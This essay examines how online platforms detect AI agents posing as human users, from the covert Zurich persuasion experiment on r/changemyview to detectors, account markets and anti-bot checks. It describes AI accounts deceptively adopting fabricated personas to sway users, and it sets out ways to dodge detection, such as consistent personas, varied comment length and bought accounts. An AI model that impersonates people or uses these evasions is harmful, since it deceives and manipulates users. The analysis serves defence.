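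Most of the work of building such a record was writing, which language models now do for almost nothing. The best public evidence of how much standing accounts written by models can earn comes from an experiment conducted on Reddit without its users' knowledge.

### Four months on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and a poster who reconsiders awards the successful commenter a "delta". The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive language models are. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

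1. A model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, models saw only the post. In the "personalised" condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the reply came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.
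3. The system wrote 16 drafts, and a model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that their owners or moderators later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%. This is about two and a half times the human rate, though the two rates may be based on different ways of counting comments.

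The accounts also earned more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 34 accounts in *How Far Did They Go?*, so on average each wrote about 52 comments, or three a week, and gained about 300 karma. That is a believable record for an ordinary member, and it was cheap to produce. The typical comment had 226 words, or about 300 tokens. At the hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens used earlier, writing 16 drafts of each of 52 comments would cost about 25 cents, plus the cost of reading the threads.

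An account therefore no longer needs a human author to earn votes and deltas. If the agents on a forum were all like these, a delta would be evidence against an account being human, since a generic AI comment was about six times as likely to win one as a human comment.

### What the members and Reddit noticed

The researchers report that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because members may have had suspicions that they didn't post. In their announcement of 26 April 2025, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators had to clarify that the forum's Rule 3 didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts named there. The rule evidently discourages members from voicing such suspicions in ordinary threads.

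Reddit did better than the members at catching the accounts. The moderators listed 13 still-active accounts and wrote that Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms of service. If there were 34 in all, Reddit had removed 21, or 62%. According to 404 Media, Reddit didn't know about the experiment until afterwards, so it presumably caught them through its ordinary controls. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that nobody caught the bots. It also reports a similar result from 2018, when Reddit's routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282 Russian-linked accounts with any karma before Reddit began investigating them.

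The experiment didn't test whether an agent can maintain a consistent persona. The published procedure didn't include showing the models an account's earlier comments, so an account could have given conflicting details about its life. A careful reader of its history might have noticed, but this is easy to fix by giving the model a record of what the account has already claimed.

Other patterns appear only across many comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that half were between 200 and 256 words long. About 93% contained disagreement or correction, 75% cited outside sources and 65% appealed to personal experience. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human replies made no claim to authority. These differences are large, but the human figures come from other threads, and a language model did the labelling. An operator could also remove the most obvious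 pattern by asking for comments of varying length.

### The dispute over the experiment

The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators said they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also objected that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

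The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter scrutiny, but judged the risks minimal and said it had no power to block publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit sent legal demands, and the researchers abandoned the study.

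The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without deceiving anyone. That method suits research on persuasion, but it can't show whether live members and Reddit's controls would notice an agent. A platform could test this with its members' consent, by telling them that test accounts will appear at some point during the year.

### Whether people can tell in conversation

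Forum members mostly read what others write, but they can also ask questions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether questioning helps people tell a human from a machine. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The study recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. It included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

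| Machine | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The persona was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Instructions to adopt it doubled GPT-4.5's success rate and would cost an operator nothing. Interrogators chose the real person over GPT-4.5 with this persona in only 27% of games. Their verdict that a participant was human therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.27 ÷ 0.73, or 0.37, which is below 1, so a platform would have been right more often by reversing their verdicts.

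Most interrogators made small talk, which worked poorly. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either tactic, and a forum where members routinely did this to newcomers would be unpleasant. Practice might help. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), which reported an earlier test, found that people who had played more games or knew more about language models were more accurate. In the 2025 study, neither pattern held in both groups.

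Five minutes with a stranger is a limited test, since people on a forum have months to form a view. But more text doesn't always help. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people judged whether whole discussions were AI-generated, and their accuracy rose with discussion length up to eight comments, then fell. The models in all these tests are also much less capable than current ones.

### Whether classifiers can tell from text

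Software can compare far more messages than a person can. For years the best-known tool was Botometer, which used a Twitter account's profile, posting habits, connections and wording to estimate how likely it was to be a bot. Critics objected that researchers who used it to count bots also counted many real people as bots. Botometer looked for bots that posted at high rates and repeated themselves. Agents needn't do either, so the tool is now mainly of historical interest.

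A newer approach is to detect AI-written text. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, made training examples by having models impersonate 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram. One model summarised each user's interests and opinions from past conversations, and another wrote a reply in the user's place. In half the cases, the second model was also given the five past threads most similar to the current one. An agent could use the same method to keep its persona consistent.

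They then tested their classifiers on Fox8-23, a collection of messages from real AI-driven bots on Twitter. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random AI message, or account, as more suspicious than a random human one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | One message | Average over an account's messages |
|---|---|---|
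| Binoculars, which needs no training examples | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained mainly on AI rewordings of posts | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on impersonations of users | 0.72 | 0.99 |

One message is weak evidence even for the best of these, but an account's whole output is strong evidence. With only 20 messages per account, the last classifier reached about 0.97. It would have reached about 0.995 if its errors were independent between messages and its scores followed bell curves. The shortfall is probably due to people who always write like a machine, since averaging removes only errors that vary between messages.

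The bots in Fox8-23 were easy to detect because researchers had found them, in 2023, through slips such as posts revealing that they were AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the classifiers may struggle against today's bots and shouldn't trigger automatic bans. In their data, text from the larger of two models was harder to detect. Giving the model the user's similar threads raised the best classifier's errors from 1.4% of comparisons to 4.7%.

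Detectors of machine-written text are difficult to keep up to date with new models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 Reddit comments, but one of its two detectors could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's writing in them. By that detector's estimate, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in information-seeking communities relative to other communities. This doesn't show that machine-written comments are rare, since they could have increased in both groups, and the detector would have missed many by other models.

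An account's average detector score can also hide a change of author. Suppose a detector gives human messages an average score of 0.2 and AI messages 0.8. If a person writes 200 messages and an AI agent then adds 20, the account's average rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), another detector, partly addresses this by also using the highest score, the spread of scores and the share above a threshold. A platform could also compare an account's recent messages with its older ones.

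### Buying a history

An operator can buy an account with a history instead of building one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) studied 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found that 30% of the accounts sold dated from before 2020. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts that the study identified as fraudulent. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on one marketplace, Fameswap. The average asking price was about $14,400, but the 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged only $730.

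| What the buyer gets | Price | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok account | $755 | Median listed price, 2024 study |
| Instagram account | $298 | Median listed price, 2024 study |
| New Reddit account | $0.09 | One seller's advertised price, November 2026 |
| Reddit account registered in 2022 | $0.56 | Same seller |
| One post from a Reddit account at least two months old with 500 karma | $15 | Another seller's advertised price, November 2026 |
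| One Reddit upvote | $0.02 | Same seller as the post |

The TikTok and Instagram prices are high partly because many of those accounts come with an audience. The Reddit prices are closer to the cost of merely looking established. Novaknown copied them from the sellers' websites, and nobody has measured how long the accounts last after purchase. If the prices are roughly right, four years of age adds about 46 cents to the price of an account, or 12 cents a year. The moderator's proposal that Reddit accounts be a year old before they can hide their histories would therefore have added about 12 cents to an operator's costs for each account, though demand from such a rule might push the price up for a while.

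A good reputation costs more than account age, as the $15 post shows, but an operator can buy the votes that create it. Upvotes cost 2 cents each, so a score based on votes partly measures how much someone has spent.

A history that can change hands is evidence about whoever built it. To apply it to the present, a platform has to multiply two probabilities:

P(a person runs the account now) ≈ P(a person built the history) × P(that person still runs it)

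Suppose an account's history makes it 99% likely that a person built it, but one in ten accounts with such histories has since passed to an agent. The chance that a person runs it now is then about 89%. A longer history can make it more likely that a person built the account, but not that the account has stayed with that person. It may even make that less likely, because buyers look for the most convincing accounts.

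Platforms can look for signs of a handover, such as a new device, country, language and subject all in the same week. A person who emigrates and starts a new job can produce the same signs, so a step-up check is more reasonable than removal. Platforms will also miss some sales, since a seller can include the old browser profile with the account. And if the owner lets an agent take over, the device and location may not change.

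### Digg, a site without histories

Digg, a link-sharing and discussion site founded in 2004, reopened to the public in January 2026. Its founder, Kevin Rose, knew that no single check would be enough, so he proposed combining small pieces of evidence, such as proof that members of a forum about a smart ring owned the ring, or phone data showing that they had attended the same meetup (Slashdot, *Digg Launches Its New Reddit Rival To the Public*, 2026).

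Two months later Digg closed the site and laid off much of its staff. Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that spammers had arrived within hours of the beta launch. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but could no longer trust its votes and comments. Mezzell also blamed the difficulty of drawing people away from established sites, so bots were probably not the only cause.

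Account age could barely help Digg separate people from agents, because no account on its public site was much more than two months old when the site closed. A long waiting period would have restricted every member just when the site needed them to post. A new site can ask people to link an older account from another site, but people buy and sell old accounts there.

Mezzell wrote that spammers came to Digg because Google still gave weight to links from the site. That weight reflected Digg's reputation from years earlier, and the spammers tried to exploit it much as the buyer of an aged account exploits the previous owner's reputation.

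When Digg returned in May, it no longer started from open voting by strangers. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes a site that finds AI news by following 1,000 people known for research, investment or media work in the field. This avoids most of the fake-voter problem but gives up much of what made Digg a community.

### X's campaign against chatbot replies

X has plenty of account history, but spammers change methods quickly. In February 2026 it stopped programs from replying to posts through its API unless the original poster had mentioned or quoted them, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In July it removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply automatically. Most of them posted commentary about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, described the July campaign as it happened,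 in posts collected in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous method. Some spammers generated replies with X's own chatbot, Grok, until X blocked that too. Bier said that X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, but that the same problem would once have lasted for months. If each of the 40 methods had lasted 12 to 18 hours, the spammer would have been active for 20 to 30 days of the six months. The true figure is probably higher, because X used to respond more slowly and can count only the methods it found.

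Quick responses also affect real people. In May, owners of long-standing accounts complained that X had suddenly begun treating their posts as automated, according to a second report by PiunikaWeb (2026). One thought very active accounts were the most affected. During the July campaign, X flagged one user as a spammer and reinstated them about 12 hours after they asked for a review. Bier has since said that tools and algorithms alone can hardly tell bots from people at scale, according to Digital Today.

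Text detection would also have missed most of another network. X uncovered about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts in August that were trying to influence American debate about data centres and energy, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026). Only about 200 used AI-generated content. A perfect detector of AI writing would have found about one account in a thousand, and X would have needed to trace the rest through their connections to those 200 or to one another.

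### Which records keep their value

A pattern in how spam accounts write or reply may help identify them for only a few days once a platform starts acting on it. An age requirement works for somewhat longer. If a platform unexpectedly requires accounts to be a year old, spammers can at first use only old accounts that they own or can buy. A year later, the accounts they opened when the requirement began will qualify too.

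Writing from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, is unusually durable evidence that a person built an account. Trokhymovych and colleagues could treat the Reddit messages in their dataset as human because the collection ended in October 2018. Nobody can create more accounts with a genuine record from that time, but people can sell existing ones. Anyone who joined later lacks this evidence, so it will help with a smaller share of users each year.

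An account's standing is better evidence of a person if an operator has to spend substantial time or money on it again for each account and each month. Three comments a week don't meet that condition, because four months of them cost about 25 cents. Regular attendance at meetups would meet it if somebody checks who is there. Phone data alone would not be enough to verify attendance, because one person can carry 20 phones.

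Recognition by people who know the member is probably the most durable kind of evidence. A historian whose colleagues use the same forum can't easily sell the account, since the colleagues may notice a change and can ask about it in person. An operator who wanted 1,000 such accounts would have to deceive or recruit 1,000 circles of acquaintances. The evidence lasts as long as those people stay in touch. But it doesn't help someone with no contacts on the site, and it requires members to give up some of the anonymity that brings many people to forums like Reddit.

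Platforms can also give less weight to older activity. If the weight halves every six months, activity from four years ago counts for 1/256 of its original value. A dormant account bought for 56 cents would then start with almost no standing, but so would a member returning after a long illness.

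## Whether checks can cost agents more than people

A platform doesn't need to stop agents from passing a check if passing costs their operators more than the accounts are worth. The same check has to cost honest people less than an account is worth to them. Suppose that a platform can make a check harder or easier, and that this changes everyone's cost in the same proportion. A level of difficulty that deters the operator and still admits honest people exists only if

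operator's cost per account ÷ account's value to the operator > person's cost ÷ account's value to the person

A check can deter operators even if it costs them less than it costs honest people. If an account is worth $1 to a spammer and $20 to an honest member, a check that costs the spammer $1.50 and the member $15 deters only the spammer. The number of accounts doesn't change this, because an operator who pays 10,000 times also earns 10,000 times. Operators get around a costly check mainly by spreading one payment over many accounts or by buying what the check requires for less than ordinary people can.

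### Computation

The oldest proposal of this kind is Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), which suggested requiring a sender's computer to solve a small mathematical problem for each email. The problem must be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many must take about as much computation per problem as solving one. One of their examples is finding a square root modulo a large prime. For a 1,024-bit prime, the known methods take about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one.

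The sender's program must solve a problem built from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so nobody can reuse an answer for another recipient. The recipient's program discards mail without a valid answer. People can exempt their regular correspondents, and an authority can sell senders of legitimate bulk mail a shortcut. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) gives the example of 10 seconds of computing per message, which limits one computer to at most 8,640 emails a day.

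Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the problems would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and asked how far above that rate a limit on spammers could be set. They did the calculation separately for spammers who buy their own computers and spammers who take over other people's.

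| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers use infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Each computer must earn $2 a day, and an email earns 0.1 cents | Spammers control a million computers, and spam must fall to 1% of legitimate email |
| Most emails per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work needed per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the honest average | 33 times, or 8 times if honest senders have slower computers | 4 times |

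Some people send so much email that they would exceed even a limit of four or eight times the average. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that between 0.6% and 1.6% sent more than the daily limits allowed. Many people turn on their computers shortly before sending their mail, while a spammer's machines can work all night. When Laurie and Clayton converted the limits to hourly ones, they found that the scheme would inconvenience 5% or 13% of legitimate users, depending on the limit.

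The second calculation is more damaging because a spammer who steals computing time pays almost nothing for it. Their figures for prices and infections are more than twenty years old, but the method still applies to any check that requires computation. They thought that exempting trusted senders would make the scheme complex and fragile. A platform with human-likelihood scores could do something similar by requiring more computation from low-scoring accounts, but then the score, more than the computation, would be separating people from agents.

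Proof of work has since returned as a defence against AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Anubis, a free program that websites install, makes a visitor's browser try numbers until a code computed from one of them starts with four zeros. This takes 65,536 attempts on average, and success gives the visitor access for seven days. In *Anubis* (August 2025), Ormandy calculated how much computing time a crawler would need under the default setting. A virtual machine from Google's free tier could make about two million attempts a second, so it would need about six minutes to get a week's access to 11,508 sites.

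Honest visitors spend more time on the same work because their browsers do it less efficiently. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) estimates that a purpose-built program solves the problem Anubis sets in 1.3 milliseconds and a browser script in 130 milliseconds, and that a visitor waits one to five seconds in total, including the page load and reload. An operator using the purpose-built program could therefore do the work for 10,000 accounts in 13 seconds. If the site made the problem hard enough to take the operator 10 seconds per account, an ordinary browser would need about 17 minutes. Zakaria calls Anubis a "regressive tax" because people with weak devices wait longest.

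Anubis may still help against large-scale crawling, as its makers intended. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that proof of work makes such crawling more expensive without asking visitors for personal data or making them solve a puzzle. The paper also notes that capable bots can run the calculation in a real browser or send it to another server, and that Anubis's own documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods such as fingerprinting. Proof of work is less effective against an agent in a discussion than against a crawler, because the agent's operator already pays for a language model to write each post, and a millisecond of ordinary computing adds almost nothing to that cost.

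### Phone numbers

Most platforms ask a new user for a phone number and text it a code. This puts little burden on honest users, because most people already have a number and lose only a few seconds and some privacy. Operators of agents pay whatever a SIM farm charges. SIM farms keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and sell the codes that platforms send to them.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has published daily prices for such codes since 2024, for more than 500 platforms. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that its averages give more weight to offers with more codes in stock. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices for the year to July 2025:

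| By country, across platforms | Price | By platform, across countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The prices are consistent with a seller's November 2026 advertisement of a new Reddit account for 9 cents. They are so low partly because one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, as the index's co-lead Anton Dek points out. A seller recovers the card's cost by selling codes for popular apps and profits from the rest. An honest person can also reuse a number across platforms, but has to buy a whole phone contract to get it.

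When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large seller and over 90% of the time with codes from another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now block virtual ones. If a buyer pays 10 cents for every attempt, a 21% success rate raises the cost of a working code to 48 cents. Rejecting bad numbers is a real improvement for the platform and asks nothing more of most people.

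The high prices in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, suggest that regulation can also help. But an operator can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about American politics. On WhatsApp and Telegram, by contrast, other users can see which country a number is from. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. If a forum hides members' numbers, an operator can buy numbers from whichever country is cheapest, unless the forum trusts some countries' numbers less than others, which would penalise honest people who live there.

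Governments have also acted against the sellers. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. That October, police from four countries seized about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards from one network. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* connects that network to more than 49 million accounts. If raids and bans raise the price of a code, every platform benefits, but a code for X would still cost only a dollar after a tenfold rise.

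### A dollar a year

In a trial that began on 17 October 2023, X required new users in New Zealand and the Philippines to verify a phone number and then pay about $1 a year to post, reply or like posts on the web, according to its *Not A Bot* (2023). Those who didn't pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts. X's owner, Elon Musk, argued that a bot cost "a fraction of a penny" to set up and that operators would also need a new payment method for each account, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk to Charge New X/Twitter Users $1 a Year*.

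Unlike a phone check, a fee must be paid again every year and has no bulk discount, so 10,000 accounts cost 10,000 times as much as one. The payment method may matter more than the dollar, because a platform can refuse a card that has already paid for several accounts. An operator with stolen cards can avoid both the fee and the card limit. X promised to share results "soon", but its page about the trial still had none in July 2026, so the fee's effect on bots is unknown.

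The burden on honest people depends on where they live. New Zealand's minimum wage at the time was NZ$22.70 an hour, and the minimum in Metro Manila was ₱610 for an eight-hour day.

| | New Zealand | Philippines (Metro Manila) |
|---|---|---|
| X's annual fee | NZ$1.43 | ₱42.51 |
| Minimum wage per hour | NZ$22.70 | ₱76 |
| Work needed to pay the fee | 4 minutes | 33 minutes |

Half an hour's work a year is a modest price for someone who uses X daily, but it may be too much for someone who only wants to reply to one post. X could have charged both groups four minutes' wages. In Manila that would have been about ₱5, or 8 US cents, which is also what an American phone code for X costs, according to the Jerusalem Post. Operators would then have signed up through the Philippines, and the fee would have deterred them no more than the phone check does. It is therefore hard to set a fee that is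 both fair across countries and high enough to deter operators, unless the platform can verify where people live.

In the earlier deterrence example, an account earned 10 cents a day and would earn back a $1 fee in 10 days. A larger deposit might meet the condition better, because an honest member would get it back after a year of good conduct. But it would deter only operators whose accounts the platform can catch within that year, and the member would still need to have the money upfront.

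### What a touch or a selfie proves

Other checks require a person to be present briefly. Reddit's Steve Huffman said that with Face ID or Touch ID, "a human has to touch, or do or look at something", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

A passkey works much like device attestation, but the device makes a separate key pair for each account and signs the site's random number only after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The site receives a valid signature and the device's report that somebody unlocked it, but never the fingerprint itself. Software can imitate a device and send the same report, so an operator may not need a person to unlock anything unless the site also requires device attestation.

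| Check | What passing shows, if nobody has faked it | Why it doesn't show uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Someone with access to the private key approved the login | One device can hold passkeys for many accounts |
| Fingerprint or face unlock | Someone whose finger or face the device recognises was there | The site can't compare fingers or faces across accounts |
| Selfie liveness check | A living person was in front of the camera | The same person can appear for other accounts, unless the site compares faces |
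| Hand wave | A living person moved a hand in front of the camera | A hand is difficult to match with one seen earlier |

To use selfies as evidence of uniqueness, a platform must keep some record of every face and search those records each time somebody new applies. Hutchinson suggests that X's planned hand wave could be less intrusive, which is probably true, but it would also make it harder for X to notice that one person had waved for 50 accounts. Deepfakes, which can defeat camera checks without any person present, are a separate problem that banks have had to deal with first.

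None of these checks shows who wrote a post, because a member can pass one and then hand over to an agent. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that a check should connect a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. A forum could do this by having the member's device display each post and, once the member touches the sensor, sign a short code computed from the text. The signature would help assign responsibility by showing that somebody had approved those words, but it wouldn't show that the person had composed them or even read them carefully.

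These checks at least make an operator use human time. But if a touch takes two seconds, one person can provide 10,000 in under six hours, and people already sell this kind of labour.

### Paid solvers

Motoyama and co-authors studied the market for human CAPTCHA solving in 2010. Spammers' software sent each puzzle to a service, which passed it to a worker in a low-wage country and returned the answer within seconds. Services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles, and some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand. The researchers concluded that a CAPTCHA was best understood as a small charge on the attacker, to be weighed against the value of an account. Adler and colleagues reported that by 2024 the price was still a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

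Measured this way, a puzzle costs honest people more than it costs operators. At New Zealand's 2023 minimum wage, about US$13 an hour, 10 seconds of a person's time is worth almost 4 cents, while the cheapest solving service in 2010 charged a tenth of a cent per puzzle. But a visitor may not mind losing 10 seconds, and an account can be worth far more to a real member than to a spammer. The condition can therefore still hold for very low-value spam, though it fails easily once an account earns even a cent.

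Automation has made it even cheaper for operators to get past checks. Agents now solve many puzzles themselves, so the price of human labour matters only for work that machines can't do. *Clear Human Web* cites a study of seven solving services and six agents, which found challenge-based defences broadly ineffective.

### Making every account pay rent

A check at sign-up has the further weakness that an operator pays once and keeps the account. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose charging human effort again and again. Their system divides time into windows, such as months, and each account must solve at least one fresh task in every window to remain active. They prove that the cost of keeping accounts active grows in proportion to their number, given four assumptions:

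1. People usually solve a task before its deadline, and software rarely does.
2. Each answer is valid only for one account, one window and one task.
3. Late answers don't count, so nobody can stockpile them.
4. One person can solve only a limited number of tasks per window.

The proof is short. If an operator employs *m* people, and each can solve at most *τ* tasks in a window, then

accounts kept active in a window ≤ *m* × *τ*

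To keep *s* accounts active, the operator needs at least *s* ÷ *τ* people in each window. Old accounts therefore lose the advantage they have elsewhere, because keeping a stockpile of them active requires people every month. Renting labour doesn't avoid this requirement, since the minimum includes hired workers.

A great deal depends on the size of *τ*, which the theorem doesn't specify. If each account requires one 30-second task a month, one person working 160 hours a month could keep 19,200 accounts active. The cost would still technically be linear in the number of accounts.

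The first assumption is more doubtful. Maleki and colleagues tested four types of task on 30 people and on publicly available models that they don't name.

| Task | People who succeeded | Average time for people | Models' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted image | 92% | 6 seconds | 12% |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 12 seconds | 18% |
| Speak or move in response to a prompt | 100% | 8 seconds | About 0% |
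| Follow or select moving targets | 95% | 15 seconds | About 0% |

Slowness explains a significant part of the models' failures. On the image task they took 18 seconds on average, three times as long as people, and faster models would close that gap even if they were no better at recognising images. The models used standard interfaces and had no special training, so their scores of zero on speech and moving targets may mean that they had no suitable way to respond. An operator could connect a model to a speech generator or a program that controls the pointer.

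The paper relies partly on image recognition studies from 2018 and 2019 for evidence that people have a lasting advantage. In the more recent puzzle tests, agents solved most of some sets but almost none of a newly invented one. Maleki and colleagues accept that platforms will have to replace tasks as AI improves, and their result requires only that each window have one type of task that software can't do. But developers can train agents on new types of task, so a platform might have to keep inventing them and find out quickly when each one fails.

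The proof treats the software's contribution as negligible, but even at the 18% success rate in the table, an operator with 10,000 accounts would keep 1,800 active each month without employing anyone. To have 10,000 active accounts, an operator could open about 56,000 and use whichever ones passed. If attempts are independent, allowing a second one would reduce the share of people who fail the reasoning task from 15% to about 2%, but would raise the software's success rate from 18% to 33%.

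Maleki and colleagues also say that platforms must offer alternatives to people who can't see, hear or move well enough for a given task. An agent's operator can choose those alternatives too, so the system is only as hard for an agent to pass as the easiest task available.

### The price of 10,000 accounts

Suppose an operator wants to keep 10,000 accounts on X for a year. A one-time phone check at 10 cents per code would cost $1,000, or about $1,100 if only 90% of the codes work and the operator pays for every attempt. A monthly 30-second human task per account would take 83 hours of labour a month, about half of one full-time job, and 1,000 hours over the year.

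The table values that labour in three ways. The first triples the lowest solving price from 2010, assuming a CAPTCHA took a worker about 10 seconds. The other two use the 2023 minimum wages. All the figures assume that X removes none of the accounts and that software can't do the task.

| Check | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|
| One phone code per account | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Monthly task, at the 2010 solving price | $30 | $360 |
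| Monthly task, at Metro Manila's minimum wage | $112 | $1,340 |
| Monthly task, at New Zealand's minimum wage | $1,120 | $13,400 |

The monthly task becomes the more expensive check in the ninth month at Manila's wage, and after almost three years at the old solving price. An operator can pay workers in Manila 13 cents per account for a year of these tasks, but honest New Zealanders have to do their own, which takes six minutes a year, worth about US$1.30 at the minimum wage.

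The comparison favours the phone check if X removes accounts quickly. If X removes 10% of the operator's accounts each month, the operator has to spend $100 a month on 1,000 replacement codes, on top of the original $1,000. That recurring cost is nearly as large as the cost of the monthly task, while honest members pay for the phone check only once.

Neither check would deter the operator in the earlier example, whose accounts each earned about $3 a month. At Manila's wage, the task costs 1.1 cents per account per month and would have to take more than two hours to use up those earnings. If an agent could do the task for 0.16 cents, the cost of answering a question in the earlier example, the total for all 10,000 accounts would be $16 a month.

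A platform could make it much harder for the operator to get human tasks done by setting them for everyone at the same time. If all members had to complete a 30-second task within the same five minutes, one worker could do at most ten, and the operator would need 1,000 workers at once. The total labour would still be 83 hours, but recruiting and coordinating 1,000 people is harder than hiring one. Honest members would also have to be awake and free at that time, wherever they lived, or lose their standing until the next month.

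## What peer-to-peer networks learned about fake identities

In 2002, Douceur derived the same requirement, that everyone be tested at the same moment, for peer-to-peer networks. In these networks, members' computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. To guard against faulty or hostile members, the network gives the same job to several of them, for instance by keeping a file on five computers. This fails if one operator runs all five. Douceur asked whether a member could establish, without help from any authority, that two strangers were separate participants.

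### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

Douceur chose assumptions that favour the defenders. In his model, every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and members can encrypt what they send. If an attacker can present several identities under these conditions, an attacker can also do so on the real internet.

Two strangers can show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. A member can therefore test the resources behind each identity by demanding a quick reply, the storage of a large amount of random data, or the solution to a computational puzzle. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

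1. An attacker with *r* times the resources of the weakest honest member can present at least *r* identities, rounded down. The weakest member has to be able to pass the test, so passing it *r* times takes no more than *r* times that member's resources.
2. If a member tests identities at different times, an attacker can present any number of them, because the computer that passed the test for one identity is then free to pass it for the next.
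3. If members also accept anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.
4. If honest members don't coordinate the times of their tests, even an attacker as weak as the weakest member can show a different identity to each group of *q* members, and each group will vouch for the one it tested.

Suppose the weakest member has an old phone and the attacker has computers as powerful as 1,000 such phones. Testing everyone at once would limit the attacker to about 1,000 identities. If the members instead run a one-minute test whenever somebody applies, a single old phone can pass 1,440 tests a day. If 10,000 honest members each test newcomers on their own schedule, and 50 members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with one phone can get 200 identities accepted. If each hostile participant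 has 200 identities, a network that could withstand a third of its identities being hostile could withstand only one hostile participant in 600.

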